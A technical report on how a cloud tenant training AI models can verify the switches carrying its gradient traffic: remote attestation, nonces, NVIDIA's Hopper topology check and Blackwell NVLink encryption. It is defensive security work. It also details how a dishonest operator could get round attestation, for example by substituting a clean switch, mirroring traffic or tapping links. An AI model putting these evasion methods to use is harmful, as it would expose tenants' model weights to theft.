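# How a cloud tenant can check the switches that carry its AI training traffic

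## What a tenant needs in order to check a switch it does not own

Companies that develop large AI models often train them on rented hardware. A cloud company (the operator) owns the data center, and the developer (the tenant) rents part or all of a cluster. A cluster consists of servers full of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of training, and the fabric, the switches and links that connect the servers. The tenant chooses the software on its servers, but it mostly has to trust the switches without checking them, because the operator owns and configures them and often shares them among customers.

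Remote attestation lets a device prove to a distant party what firmware and software it started with. Cloud customers already use it to check processors and, more recently, GPUs. Many switches can produce the same sort of proof, but usually only their owner can ask for it.

### The path of one gradient

A developer might rent 2,048 GPUs in 256 servers of eight. During training, many GPUs hold copies of the same weights (the numbers that make up the model) and work on different slices of the data. After each step, every copy has its own gradient, a list of proposed changes to the weights, and the gradients must be combined before any copy can continue. NVIDIA's communication library NCCL, which the training framework PyTorch can call, commonly handles this exchange, according to the background material in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

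Suppose a GPU in one server needs to send a piece of gradient to a GPU at the far end of the hall. The first server's network card reads the piece from GPU memory and splits it into packets. The packets go to a leaf switch, which connects a group of servers, and then to a spine switch, which connects the leaf switches. From there they go through another leaf switch to the second server's network card and into the second GPU.

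The tenant's software runs the two GPUs. The tenant's driver also gives the network cards work, but the operator normally decides what firmware they run. Only the operator controls the three switches. It installs their operating system, holds the administrator passwords and assigns their ports to customers. A leaf may serve only this tenant if the tenant rents whole racks, but the spine very likely carries other customers' packets too.

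GPUs inside one server skip this route and communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, through NVSwitch chips. The operator can control those chips too. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of confidential computing on NVIDIA's eight-GPU B300 servers, reports that software on the operator's side programs the NVSwitches before the tenant's virtual machine boots. Snapshots of the weights travel to storage over another set of switches, the frontend network.

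Whoever controls a switch can copy packets to a spare port, alter them or send them somewhere else. Gradients are worth stealing because the final weights are the starting weights plus all the updates computed from the gradients. A full record of the exchanges, together with one early snapshot of the weights and the training recipe, is therefore nearly enough to reconstruct the model.

If the two ends encrypt packets with keys that only the tenant holds, whoever runs the switch cannot read the packets, and the receiving end can detect any that were altered. The operator can still drop or delay packets, and record which servers exchange data and how much. Some providers already encrypt traffic; *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives Amazon's cloud as an example. But a tenant that leaves encryption to the provider has to trust the provider with the keys.

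### How attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334, gave the field its common vocabulary. It defines roles but not message formats. The attester is the device being checked, and it produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result. The relying party acts on the result, for example by releasing a decryption key. An endorser vouches that the device measures and signs properly, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements that correct software should produce. The manufacturer usually fills these last two roles.

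In one use case for remote attestation, a network operator checks laptops and other machines before letting them connect. The switch or router is the relying party, and the customer's machine is the attester, which has to provide evidence about its own state. A tenant that wants to check a switch needs the same procedure with these roles reversed, so that the switch is the attester and the tenant is the relying party. It is an open question who should be the verifier.

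Measured boot begins when the switch powers on. Code in read-only memory takes a hash of the bootloader, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the bootloader changes, and only then starts it. The bootloader does the same to the operating system kernel, and so on upward. The fingerprints are often stored in a register that software can extend but never overwrite. When a new measurement *m* arrives, the chip replaces the register's value *r* with H(*r* ‖ *m*), the hash of the old value and the new measurement joined end to end. A malicious kernel can add entries after it has started, but it cannot remove the entry that recorded its own loading. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer that it is sound, which is why engineers call it a root of trust.

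The security hardware turns the register into evidence by signing its contents with a private key that never leaves the device. The manufacturer has issued a certificate for the matching public key, and the verifier follows the chain from that certificate to a manufacturer's root certificate it already trusts. The verifier then compares the measurements with the reference values, and may require an exact match or accept any of several approved versions.

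An old signature would pass all of these checks, so the verifier also sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the device signs together with the measurements. A correct nonce proves that the device signed after the verifier generated the nonce, but not that the measurements are recent. A switch that last booted in March will return March's measurements in June under a June signature. Repairs can also reboot or replace devices after a check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a training run that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, with hardware faults causing 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A tenant that checks its fabric only on the first day will soon be relying on devices that have rebooted since or that nobody has checked.

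Birkholz and colleagues allow either a timestamp from a trustworthy clock or an epoch identifier in place of the nonce. An epoch identifier is a value that a central source broadcasts to everyone at intervals. Epoch identifiers look attractive for a fabric with hundreds of switches, because the verifier doesn't have to remember a separate nonce for each request. But the tenant would have to ask who runs the source, because an operator that ran it could know the identifiers in advance and collect signatures early.

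### Passports and background checks

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways a result can reach the relying party. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and presents that result to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier and waits for the result. The relying party can also run the verifier on its own machine.

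For a shared switch, a passport takes less work because one result can serve every customer until it expires. It also hides the evidence from customers. An honest operator has a reason to want this, since evidence reveals firmware versions and some customers may be attackers, who could better target a device they know runs a weak version. But because the tenant never sees the evidence, how far it can trust the result depends entirely on who the verifier was and when it checked the evidence. With a background check, the tenant can choose both the verifier and the nonce.

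So the operator and the tenant have reasons to prefer different models. RFC 9334 offers a partial solution. Before accepting a verifier's results, the relying party, here the tenant, can require the verifier to attest to its own software. The operator could then keep its firmware versions private and still show the tenant that the verifier runs a program the tenant has inspected.

### Five conditions

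For a tenant facing a switch that belongs to someone else, the general scheme comes down to five conditions.

1. The tenant has a channel to the device. Switches normally take attestation requests over the management network, the separate network through which the operator administers its equipment, and tenants have no access to it. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, who adapted the scheme to routers and switches, assume that the verifier belongs to the network's operator. The channel can pass through an intermediary, but some path for questions and answers has to exist.

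2. The tenant chooses the nonce. If the operator chooses it, the operator can collect a signed answer while the switch is clean, load other software, and hand over the old answer later. NVIDIA documents one procedure in which the caller asks a machine's management controller, a small separate computer used for administration, for signed measurements, waits while the controller gathers them and then fetches the result. A tenant that cannot reach such a controller has to rely on the operator to pass its nonce along.

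3. Certificates and reference values come from someone other than the operator. Otherwise the operator could write its own switch software, declare its hash to be the correct one and sign with a key of its own making. NVIDIA runs a public web service for its device certificates and uses a standard file format, CoRIM, for reference measurements. A tenant that uses them trusts the manufacturer in place of the operator, which still leaves somebody to trust.

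4. The tenant has proof that this device carries its traffic. A valid signature from a healthy switch shows that a healthy switch exists somewhere, and an operator could pass off evidence from a clean switch in a storeroom as evidence about the one in the path. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar point about laptops: a company may want to admit only the machines it owns, and a check that accepts every healthy laptop of the right make cannot tell it which those are. The tenant also has to know its own path. Large fabrics spread packets over many spines, and the sender usually doesn't learn which ones. MRC, a network protocol that OpenAI developed with several hardware companies, uses static source routing, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *900M ChatGPT Users Drive OpenAI Network Infrastructure Push*. Under source routing the sender specifies the route, so a tenant would at least have a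 list of switches to ask about. It would still lack proof that the packets went where the list said.

5. The evidence covers the settings that matter as well as the boot code. An administrator can tell a perfectly genuine switch to mirror one customer's packets to another port. No firmware changes, and the boot measurements stay as they were. The same goes for the rules that assign ports to customers, the routing tables and the list of administrator accounts, all of which can change at any moment after boot.

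Manufacturers are making progress on firmware measurement. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs and requirements, has a security specification called S.O.L.I.D. that covers servers, routers and switches. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, the specification requires a root of trust to measure a device's firmware and expose the measurements through SPDM, a standard protocol for querying components. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support in several generations of network cards and in the NVLink 6 switch chip. A tenant needs the switch to produce signed firmware measurements, but also needs a way to request them and to identify the switch that produced them.

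### What "direct" access can mean

An operator that offers its customers direct access to switch evidence could mean any of three arrangements. In the first, the tenant's own verifier connects to the switch, sends a nonce and reads the signed reply. In the second, the tenant gives a nonce to the operator, whose software passes it to the switch and returns the signed evidence. The operator cannot alter that evidence without invalidating its signature. In the third, the operator runs the whole check itself and reports a verdict, such as a green light on a dashboard.

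Querying a switch directly is only slightly better for a tenant than having the operator relay the query. The signature comes from inside the switch either way. An operator that relays the query can refuse, stall, or send it to a different switch. A tenant that queries directly still sends its packets over the operator's cables to an address the operator assigned, so it can also reach the wrong switch.

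A tenant loses the most assurance when it receives only a bare verdict, because it has no signature from the switch to check and no nonce in the switch's reply. It learns only what the operator believes or wants it to believe. A verdict signed by the manufacturer's verifier over the tenant's nonce is much stronger, even if the operator delivers it, because the operator can't forge the verifier's signature any more than it can forge the switch's.

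### Whom the tenant is guarding against

How much of this a tenant needs depends on which attacker it is worried about. The mildest case is another tenant, which rents servers on the same fabric but has no administrator rights. It has to find a flaw in the switch software or a mistake in the settings that keep customers apart. The operator wants to catch this attacker as much as the victim does, so a competent operator's assessment of the switches may be enough.

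A compromised operator is a well-meaning company whose staff or systems have come under someone else's control. An intruder with stolen credentials, or a bribed technician, might load altered firmware onto a spine switch. The intruder may also control the program that decides whether the switch passes the check, in which case the tenant cannot trust a passing result. Signed evidence that includes the tenant's own nonce is more reliable, provided the intruder cannot extract the signing key from the chip.

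A dishonest operator is the hard case because it controls the building as well as the passwords. It can present one switch for inspection and route traffic through another, change the settings an hour after the check, or open the switch's case. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, which is why owners often prefer to trust only equipment on their own premises. A cloud tenant has to rely on equipment on the operator's premises. The last two conditions, on traffic and on settings, matter most against a dishonest operator, but meeting all five still would not rule out an attack on the hardware itself.

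Confidential computing defends against the same adversaries inside the server by encrypting a virtual machine's memory so that the host's administrator cannot read it. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology can make attacks by the host or other tenants harder, but that it has known weaknesses and no security certifications. Memory encryption also does not, on its own, protect packets that have left the server.

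### What AI developers have asked of cloud providers

AI developers have said little in public about proof from the network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out what a provider should guarantee to a company that runs a model on the provider's machines, including isolated memory, signed proof of the running code and, optionally, limits on what the provider's staff can reach. It does not cover training or links between accelerators, such as NVLink and InfiniBand. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that the limits on staff access can be hard for outsiders to verify; a third party checked them for Amazon's Nitro system.

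OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for "network and tenant isolation guarantees" and for careful design of management networks. It also named the threats: flaws on the provider's side, other tenants, and cloud engineers or technicians who act without authority or on behalf of an adversary. But it asked for attestation of GPUs rather than switches. In 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require services that host AI models, among others, to secure the systems they control. A provider could meet that requirement without showing a customer any evidence.

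*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a nonprofit task force's draft requirements for protecting models against the most capable state attackers, is the most demanding recent text. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer as contributors, but note that a mention does not mean endorsement. The draft requires AI accelerators to attest to remote parties, authenticate one another without help from the host, and encrypt everything they send over chip-to-chip links, including NVLink. These requirements mostly aim to remove the need to trust the switch, by ensuring that it carries only data it cannot read. For boot checks on other components, the draft defers to existing government frameworks and the organization's own policies.

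## Hopper servers: switches assigned to a single tenant

For servers with Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted. It let the operator assign the switches to the tenant along with the GPUs, and published a program that the tenant can use to check both. The SL5 draft would instead have AI accelerators encrypt everything they send over NVLink, so that nobody has to trust the switches.

NVIDIA calls this mode Protected PCIe, or PPCIE, after the bus that connects the GPUs to the server's CPU. It works on HGX H100 and HGX H200 servers, each with eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips. The operator's hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, assigns all twelve chips to one confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts. The tenant's own drivers then control the switches. The CPU has to support either AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, the two encryption technologies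 NVIDIA named when it announced the mode's general availability.

### Why the switches need checking

NVIDIA originally treated NVLink and the NVSwitches as untrusted. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* explains that a GPU therefore had to encrypt data before sending it to another GPU, which then had to decrypt it. Both steps used the copy engine, the unit that moves blocks of data in and out of GPU memory. This added latency and could slow some workloads. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, the first software releases avoided the problem by allowing only one GPU per confidential VM.

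In Protected PCIe mode, the GPUs send each other unencrypted data over NVLink. They still encrypt the data they exchange with the VM over PCIe. The encrypted data passes through a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that the operator's software can read.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that each H100 in its test server was connected to all four NVSwitches, and warns that an attacker who intercepts traffic at the switches or on the links may be able to read or alter it. Because the links are not encrypted, attesting the switches is one of the tenant's few protections against altered switch firmware.

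### How the verifier works

The tenant runs NVIDIA's verifier inside the VM with administrator rights. NVIDIA's *Architecture* breaks the run into sixteen steps, which fall into seven stages.

1. The program counts the GPUs and switches attached to the VM. It should find eight and four.

2. It runs pre-checks to confirm that every GPU and every switch is configured for confidential computing. These pre-checks are probably weaker than the later stages. In the code that NVIDIA publishes, the function that reports whether Protected PCIe is on simply reads a setting from the driver.

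3. It collects a signed report from each GPU and has a verifier check the reports. The program continues to the switches only if the GPUs pass.

4. It does the same for the four switches. A sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows the program generating one nonce for the GPUs and a different one for the switches. For each switch, the result records whether the signature and nonce are correct, whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, and whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate. It also gives the firmware version and shows whether anyone has left the chip's debug facilities on.

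5. It compares the results with a policy, a file of rules about which results are acceptable. Version 1.x of the program came with fixed policies. NVIDIA released version 2.0.0 in January 2026 and set September 15, 2026 as the end of support for 1.x. The new version accepts a policy file from the tenant, which could, for example, refuse a firmware version that the tenant considers too old.

6. It runs the topology check, which tests whether the switches and GPUs that signed the reports are connected to one another.

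7. It sets the GPUs to a ready state and prints a table of results.

As of August 2025, the driver accepts no work in full confidential mode until the attestation software or the user turns on the ready state (NVIDIA, 2025). This keeps a tenant from accidentally starting a job on unchecked hardware. But an administrator of the VM can turn on the ready state by hand, so it doesn't prove to anyone outside the VM that the hardware was checked.

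### The topology check

The topology check protects the tenant against evidence from a clean switch somewhere else. It relies on identifiers called PDIs ("physical data interface" in NVIDIA's documentation). NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a field for a GPU's connections to NVSwitches, and its *nvSwitch Claims* lists fields for the switch's own PDI and its connections to GPUs. NVIDIA's code reads each GPU's list of switches from the opaque data, a part of the SPDM measurement response whose contents the standard leaves to the manufacturer. The GPU signs this data together with the measurements and the nonce, so the operator cannot edit the list on its way to the VM.

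The two pages name the fields but don't include a rule for comparing them. Presumably, every GPU should list the same four switches, and those should be the four that sent reports. The switches should all list the same eight GPUs.

Suppose an operator has loaded altered firmware onto switch C of a server whose switches are A, B, C and D. C can't produce a passing report, so the hypervisor presents a fake device to the VM in its place and forwards the VM's questions to E, a clean switch in another server. All four reports then have valid signatures, correct nonces and approved firmware. The identifiers give the trick away:

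| Report from | Its own identifier | Connections it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight GPUs | not among the fields | A, B, C, D |
| First switch | A | the tenant's eight GPUs |
| Second switch | B | the tenant's eight GPUs |
| Third switch | E | eight GPUs in another server |
| Fourth switch | D | the tenant's eight GPUs |

All eight GPUs list C, which sent no report, and none lists E. E also lists different GPUs from the other three switches. To hide the swap, the operator would have to change what the GPUs sign, but the program has already checked the GPUs' firmware. The operator could also substitute the other server's GPUs, but the tenant's job would then run on those GPUs and its traffic would cross the clean switches.

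A tenant that wants to repeat this comparison with its own software needs version 3.0 of the claims, because version 2.0 omits the identifiers. Version 3.0 marks them as optional and has no field for a GPU's own PDI. The tenant can check whether four switches list the same eight GPUs, but it can't match an entry to a particular GPU from the claims alone.

Someone might build a chip that takes C's place on the links and announces C's identifier while the real C answers the attestation requests. Whether this would go undetected depends on how a GPU learns its neighbors' identifiers and whether it authenticates them, which the claims pages do not cover. The chip would have to implement NVIDIA's proprietary link protocol at full speed, so very few tenants need to worry about this.

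### Who checks the reports

The tenant can check the reports inside its own VM by running NVIDIA's verification software in local mode, but the software still depends on NVIDIA's online services. It downloads the reference values from one service and uses another to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. These requests probably travel over the operator's network. The operator can block the responses but can't forge them, because NVIDIA signs them. The revocation request also includes its own nonce, which stops the operator from replaying an old "good" response for a certificate that NVIDIA has since revoked.

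In remote mode, the program sends the reports to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks them and returns a signed result. The tenant loses a little privacy, since NVIDIA learns which chips the tenant is using, but can show the signed result to others. For instance, a server that holds the keys to the training data can verify NVIDIA's signature without being able to interpret a switch report.

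Version 2.x of the program also lets the tenant collect evidence and check it in separate steps. According to NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide*, the program accepts a nonce the tenant chooses and files of evidence collected earlier. A tenant could generate the nonce in its own office, have the VM collect the reports, and send them to NVIDIA from the office.

Google Cloud's attestation interface is another possible verifier. Its message for Protected PCIe holds a list of GPU reports and a list of switch reports. Each entry in the switch list is a SwitchInfo message with fields for the switch's identifier, certificate chain and raw SPDM report. The tenant's software collects this data inside the VM and submits it for checking. All of these fields are optional, so a request without any switch reports would still be well formed. A tenant should find out how Google treats such a request before relying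 on the result. The message definitions also don't specify which machine types Google offers in this mode, or whether Google checks the reports itself or forwards them to NVIDIA.

With this verifier, Google checks its own systems. It could approve a bad report, or sign a favorable result without seeing any report. This does little harm to a tenant that keeps the raw reports, because the tenant can send them to NVIDIA or check them locally. The harm is much greater if the tenant's key server releases keys to any VM that presents Google's signed result. An intruder who controlled Google's verifier could then obtain the keys for a VM on any hardware. The tenant can prevent this by having the key server also require a result from NVIDIA, issued for a nonce that the key server chose.

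Verifiers from other companies are less independent of NVIDIA than their names suggest. Intel's Trust Authority can forward GPU evidence to NRAS and copy NVIDIA's findings into a result that Intel signs. In *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing*, the security company Confident Security announced an open-source program that collects evidence from GPUs and NVSwitches, but the program also sends that evidence to NRAS.

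A tenant should check the CPU's signed evidence about the VM before checking the GPU and switch reports. If the operator had altered the VM's software before it started, the verifier inside could print a table of passing results for any hardware. Intel also notes that the GPU's trust model relies on the CPU to establish trust in the GPU.

### Tapping the links

Attestation covers the chips at the two ends of a link, but not the wires between them. On NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink in this mode. The reply confirmed that it could, but said the attack would be hard. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find an analyzer that can decode it. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach one. The attachment might also disturb the signal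 enough to slow the server or corrupt data, which the user might notice. The reply called the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand.

These obstacles should stop a bribed technician with an hour alone in the server room. They are less likely to stop a dishonest operator, which has plenty of time to modify a board before any tenant arrives, or a state that can build its own analyzer. It is also hard to predict whether a tenant would notice a degraded link, since training clusters have many ordinary hardware faults. A tap that only listened would leave every signed report unchanged, including the identifiers in the topology check.

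### Whole servers only, and nothing outside them

The August 2025 release notes limit the mode to air-cooled HGX servers with all eight GPUs and all four switches in one VM. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers confidential containers, still lists the H100 and H200 versions in 2026. It requires the operator to assign all the GPUs on a host to one VM, so a developer that wants four GPUs has to rent eight.

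A developer that rents the 256 servers from the earlier example would run the verifier 256 times and collect reports from 2,048 GPUs and 1,024 NVSwitches. Even if all 3,072 reports were flawless, the developer would learn nothing from them about the leaf and spine switches.

Training across servers is also slower in this mode. The network card needs a feature called GPUDirect RDMA to read gradients straight from GPU memory, and the August 2025 release notes list that feature as incompatible with confidential computing. NVIDIA (2025) still listed it as unsupported in the *Secure AI Operations Guide*, first released that November. Without it, the GPU has to encrypt the gradient and put it in the bounce buffer, and the VM has to decrypt it before the network card can send it. According to *The Serialized Bridge*, earlier studies found that heavy computation on Hopper runs close to its normal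 speed in confidential mode, while jobs that move a lot of data slow down. Large training runs move a lot of data, so the mode probably suits work that fits inside one server, such as fine-tuning or running a finished model, better than it suits a run on 2,048 GPUs.

One advantage of the detour is that the tenant's own software handles every gradient before it leaves the server, so the tenant can encrypt it with its own keys before it reaches the leaf and spine switches. Encryption reduces speed further.

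Long runs are also riskier because the mode cannot replace its PCIe encryption keys while the VM is running. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with privileged access could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it or the key. A long run can also use up the numbers the GPU assigns to its encrypted transfers, which crashes the application. NVIDIA's remedy for both problems is to restart the VM. The tenant should then repeat the whole check, because the restart gives the operator another chance to choose the VM's devices.

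### Scoring against the five conditions

The mode meets the condition that the tenant have a channel to the device. The switches are attached to the VM, and the tenant's driver queries them without using the management network. The hypervisor can interfere with the messages, as in the example of switch E, but it cannot change the signed contents. The tenant also chooses the nonce, either by supplying one or by letting its own copy of the program generate one.

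NVIDIA certifies the switch's key and publishes the reference values, which meets the third condition if the tenant is willing to trust NVIDIA a great deal. NVIDIA also designs the switch, writes its firmware and runs the remote verifier. The security firm Census Labs tested H100 machines on Google Cloud with NVIDIA's and Intel's attestation services and found that the main procedures worked as expected. But it criticized firmware trust anchors that outsiders cannot independently verify, and a way of signing evidence that concentrates trust in the vendors. Although the test covered CPUs and GPUs, the criticism applies equally to NVIDIA's switches.

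The fourth condition is proof that this device carries the tenant's traffic. The mode provides strong proof inside the server but none outside it. The topology check ties the reports to particular GPUs and switches, and the server's internal fabric is small enough that the tenant knows every switch on it. However, the mode does not rule out a physical tap and may not rule out an imitation switch.

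The fifth condition requires evidence of settings as well as firmware. The signed reports contain little about settings and no routing tables, but the tenant hardly needs them because it configures the switches itself. NVIDIA lists Fabric Manager, the program that configures the NVSwitches, among the software the tenant needs before it runs the verifier. The operator might still be able to reach the switches another way, such as through the server's management controller. The reports show whether debugging is off but not which management interfaces are open, so the tenant has to rely on NVIDIA's firmware to reject the operator's commands. This argument also depends on the tenant having the switches to itself. It may not on the newer Blackwell servers, where *The Serialized Bridge* describes an NVSwitch fabric that several tenants share and the operator manages.

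## Blackwell servers: partitions of a shared NVSwitch fabric

NVIDIA reversed this arrangement with Blackwell, the generation of GPUs after Hopper. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink, and the operator keeps control of the switches. According to NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support*, the encryption places the switches outside the trusted computing base, the set of components a tenant must trust. The evidence for a Blackwell VM is therefore more limited. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists a signed GPU report and the CPU's measurements, but no report from a switch.

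Because the switches no longer belong to one VM, several tenants can share them. An operator can rent two GPUs in a server to one customer and four to another. Protected PCIe on Hopper doesn't allow this. But the operator's software decides where each tenant's NVLink traffic can go, and the tenant gets no evidence about that software. How much this matters depends mostly on how well the encryption works.

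### How the operator divides the switches

An HGX B200 or B300 server has eight GPUs and two NVSwitch chips, with nine links from each GPU to each switch. A partition is a group of GPUs that may exchange data over those links. Two programs configure the fabric, according to NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide (2019, later extended to Blackwell). The NVLink Subnet Manager (NVLSM), which NVIDIA adapted from its InfiniBand switches, writes the routing tables inside the NVSwitches. Fabric Manager sets up the links and the routing on the GPUs' side, and provides the commands that turn partitions on and off.

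On Hopper, the NVSwitches appear to the host as ordinary PCIe devices, so the hypervisor can assign them to a VM. On Blackwell, the host instead reaches them through a bridge, a chip on the GPU board that is physically the same as one of NVIDIA's network cards. The bridge gives the host limited interfaces, which Fabric Manager, NVLSM and monitoring tools use, and full interfaces, which let an administrator reset a switch or disable links.

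*NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)*, part of the documentation for the cloud management platform OpenNebula, describes one way to set up a shared server. A service VM on each host controls the switches, and tenants' VMs receive only GPUs. A tenant's driver therefore has no switch to query, so the tenant cannot run the check that works on Hopper.

Not all of NVIDIA's software supports this kind of sharing. The multi-GPU setup for confidential containers gained HGX B300 support in version 1.1.0, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, but it keeps Hopper's whole-server rule. A tenant that wants two or four GPUs therefore needs a provider with a different software stack.

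### Two tenants on one B300

Hang Yin and Kevin Wang tested such a stack in *The Serialized Bridge* (June 2026). They work for Phala, a confidential-computing company, so they have a commercial interest in the mode working, which makes their account of what it lacks more credible.

On the B300 server tested, Fabric Manager offered fifteen partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two each, and eight with one each. Turning on a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. The sizes are fixed, so a customer that needs three GPUs has to rent four.

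In a confidential VM with two GPUs, each GPU could read the other's memory, and the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on. A copy between the GPUs ran at 510 GB/s. Data moving from the VM to a GPU still goes through the bounce buffer, and Yin and Wang measured 11.3 GB/s for a single program on that path, about 1/45 of the speed between GPUs. With NVLink turned off, the GPUs had to exchange data over an ordinary network connection at about 10 MB/s, so a confidential VM with several GPUs is of little use for training unless the NVSwitches work.

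They then ran two such VMs at once on separate partitions. Each VM saw only its own two GPUs, and neither could see the bridge that leads to the switches. In an earlier test, two VMs with four GPUs each booted at the same time and passed GPU attestation, but a software problem kept them from running GPU programs.

Yin and Wang took each measurement once, during limited access to a machine they have since returned. One run is enough to show that two confidential tenants can work side by side, but it is weak evidence that they are safe from each other, because Yin and Wang tested what each VM could see in normal operation and didn't try to break out of a partition. They also didn't repeat the copy with confidential mode off, so 510 GB/s doesn't show how much the encryption slows it down.

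The researchers could not run programs on all eight GPUs because of a bug in Fabric Manager. However, a user in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, reported eight-GPU B200 systems working with full NVLink encryption. Eight-GPU operation matters for large training runs because they use whole servers. A developer that rents 256 whole servers shares their NVSwitches with no other customer, although the operator may still run Fabric Manager. Sharing mainly affects smaller customers that fine-tune a model or run a finished one.

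### What the tenant can verify

Yin and Wang set out what a tenant on a B300 partition can check and what it cannot:

| Item | Where the tenant gets the information | Can the tenant verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The VM and its memory protection | Evidence signed by the Intel CPU | Yes |
| The GPUs and their firmware | Reports signed by the GPUs | Yes |
| Confidential mode and ready state | The GPU and its driver | Yes |
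| Fabric health and NVLink topology | Status visible inside the VM | Yes, but only as a status |
| The Fabric Manager program | Nowhere | No |
| Fabric Manager's configuration | Nowhere | No |
| The routing tables in the NVSwitches | Nowhere | No |

The first two rows are the strongest because they depend on signatures that the operator cannot forge. The ready state adds little, since a VM administrator can turn it on by hand.

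A healthy status is limited evidence that the fabric works as it should. In *NVIDIA B200*, another forum thread, a user reported on an Intel-protected VM with eight B200 GPUs. The status tools showed all eighteen NVLinks between every pair of GPUs and marked every connection "OK", but any job that used more than one GPU immediately crashed with a memory error. The thread doesn't establish the cause, which may not have involved the switches. Even so, a tenant relying on the status tools alone would have concluded that the fabric worked. A healthy status also can't show that the fabric sends traffic only where it should, because a switch that delivered every packet and also copied some elsewhere would still look healthy.

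With evidence about the Fabric Manager program, the tenant could check whether the operator runs NVIDIA's version or an altered one. Evidence about the configuration would show what the operator asked that program to do. Only the routing tables show what the switches will do with a packet, and NVLSM writes those, so the tenant couldn't learn this from even a perfect report on Fabric Manager alone.

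### One wrong routing entry

Suppose tenant A rents GPUs A1 and A2, and tenant B rents B1 and B2 in the same server. A1 sends part of a gradient to A2, and the switch looks up A2 in its routing table. The entry should give a port that leads to A2, but a software fault or a deliberate change has made it give one that leads to B1.

Without encryption, the gradient would reach tenant B's GPU in readable form. B might be able to recover it if B1 accepted the packet.

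*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the encryption that prevents this. The GPU encrypts outgoing data with AES-GCM, a standard method that also attaches a tag computed from the data and the key. The receiver computes its own tag and rejects the data if the two differ. Both ends also count messages, so resending a recorded packet causes an error. The paper describes encryption for data entering and leaving the GPU in general, not for NVLink specifically, but NVLink encryption presumably works in much the same way.

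So B1 receives data it has no key for, the tag check fails, and B1 rejects the packet. Very little leaks, though tenant B might learn that somebody sent it a packet by mistake if B1 reports such errors to its driver.

However, A2 never receives its piece of the gradient, so the training job hangs or stops with an error. Packets that travel through the other switch may still arrive, but the GPUs cannot finish the step with only part of a gradient. Tenant A knows that something is wrong but cannot tell a bad routing entry from a broken link. Yin and Wang ran into a similar problem when out-of-date partition data in Fabric Manager appeared inside the VM as a memory-mapping error.

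A more careful attacker would let the gradient reach A2 unchanged and have the switch send a second copy to a port where a machine records it. The tag would still be correct and every signed report would look the same as before, so tenant A would not find out. NVIDIA hasn't said whether an operator can set up an NVSwitch this way, but the chips can copy data to several GPUs in normal operation.

The attacker would have only encrypted data, which can't be read without the key. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the keys protecting VM and GPU memory are lost when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. If NVIDIA treats link keys the same way, an attacker can't record traffic now and steal the key from the GPU next year.

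With encryption, most routing faults therefore cause an outage instead of a leak, and the rest produce a recording that nobody can read. This holds only if A1 shares its key with A2 and no other device.

### Who holds the link keys

NVIDIA has documented how a VM and a GPU agree on a key. When the driver starts, it opens an SPDM session with the GPU's firmware, and the two carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method of deriving a shared secret over a line that others can read. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this exchange but don't explain how two GPUs agree on the key for NVLink, or how one GPU checks the other's identity. NVIDIA appears not to have published an explanation elsewhere. When a user in the forum thread on NVLink encryption asked for detailed documentation, the replies didn't discuss keys. They said that dedicated hardware encrypts the data at close to full link speed,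 and referred the user to future release notes.

Two designs seem plausible. In one, the driver inside the tenant's VM creates the link key and sends it to A1 and A2 through the protected session it already has with each. The operator never sees the key, and the tenant can attest both GPUs before its driver sends it. This design would be sound even if the operator controlled every routing table.

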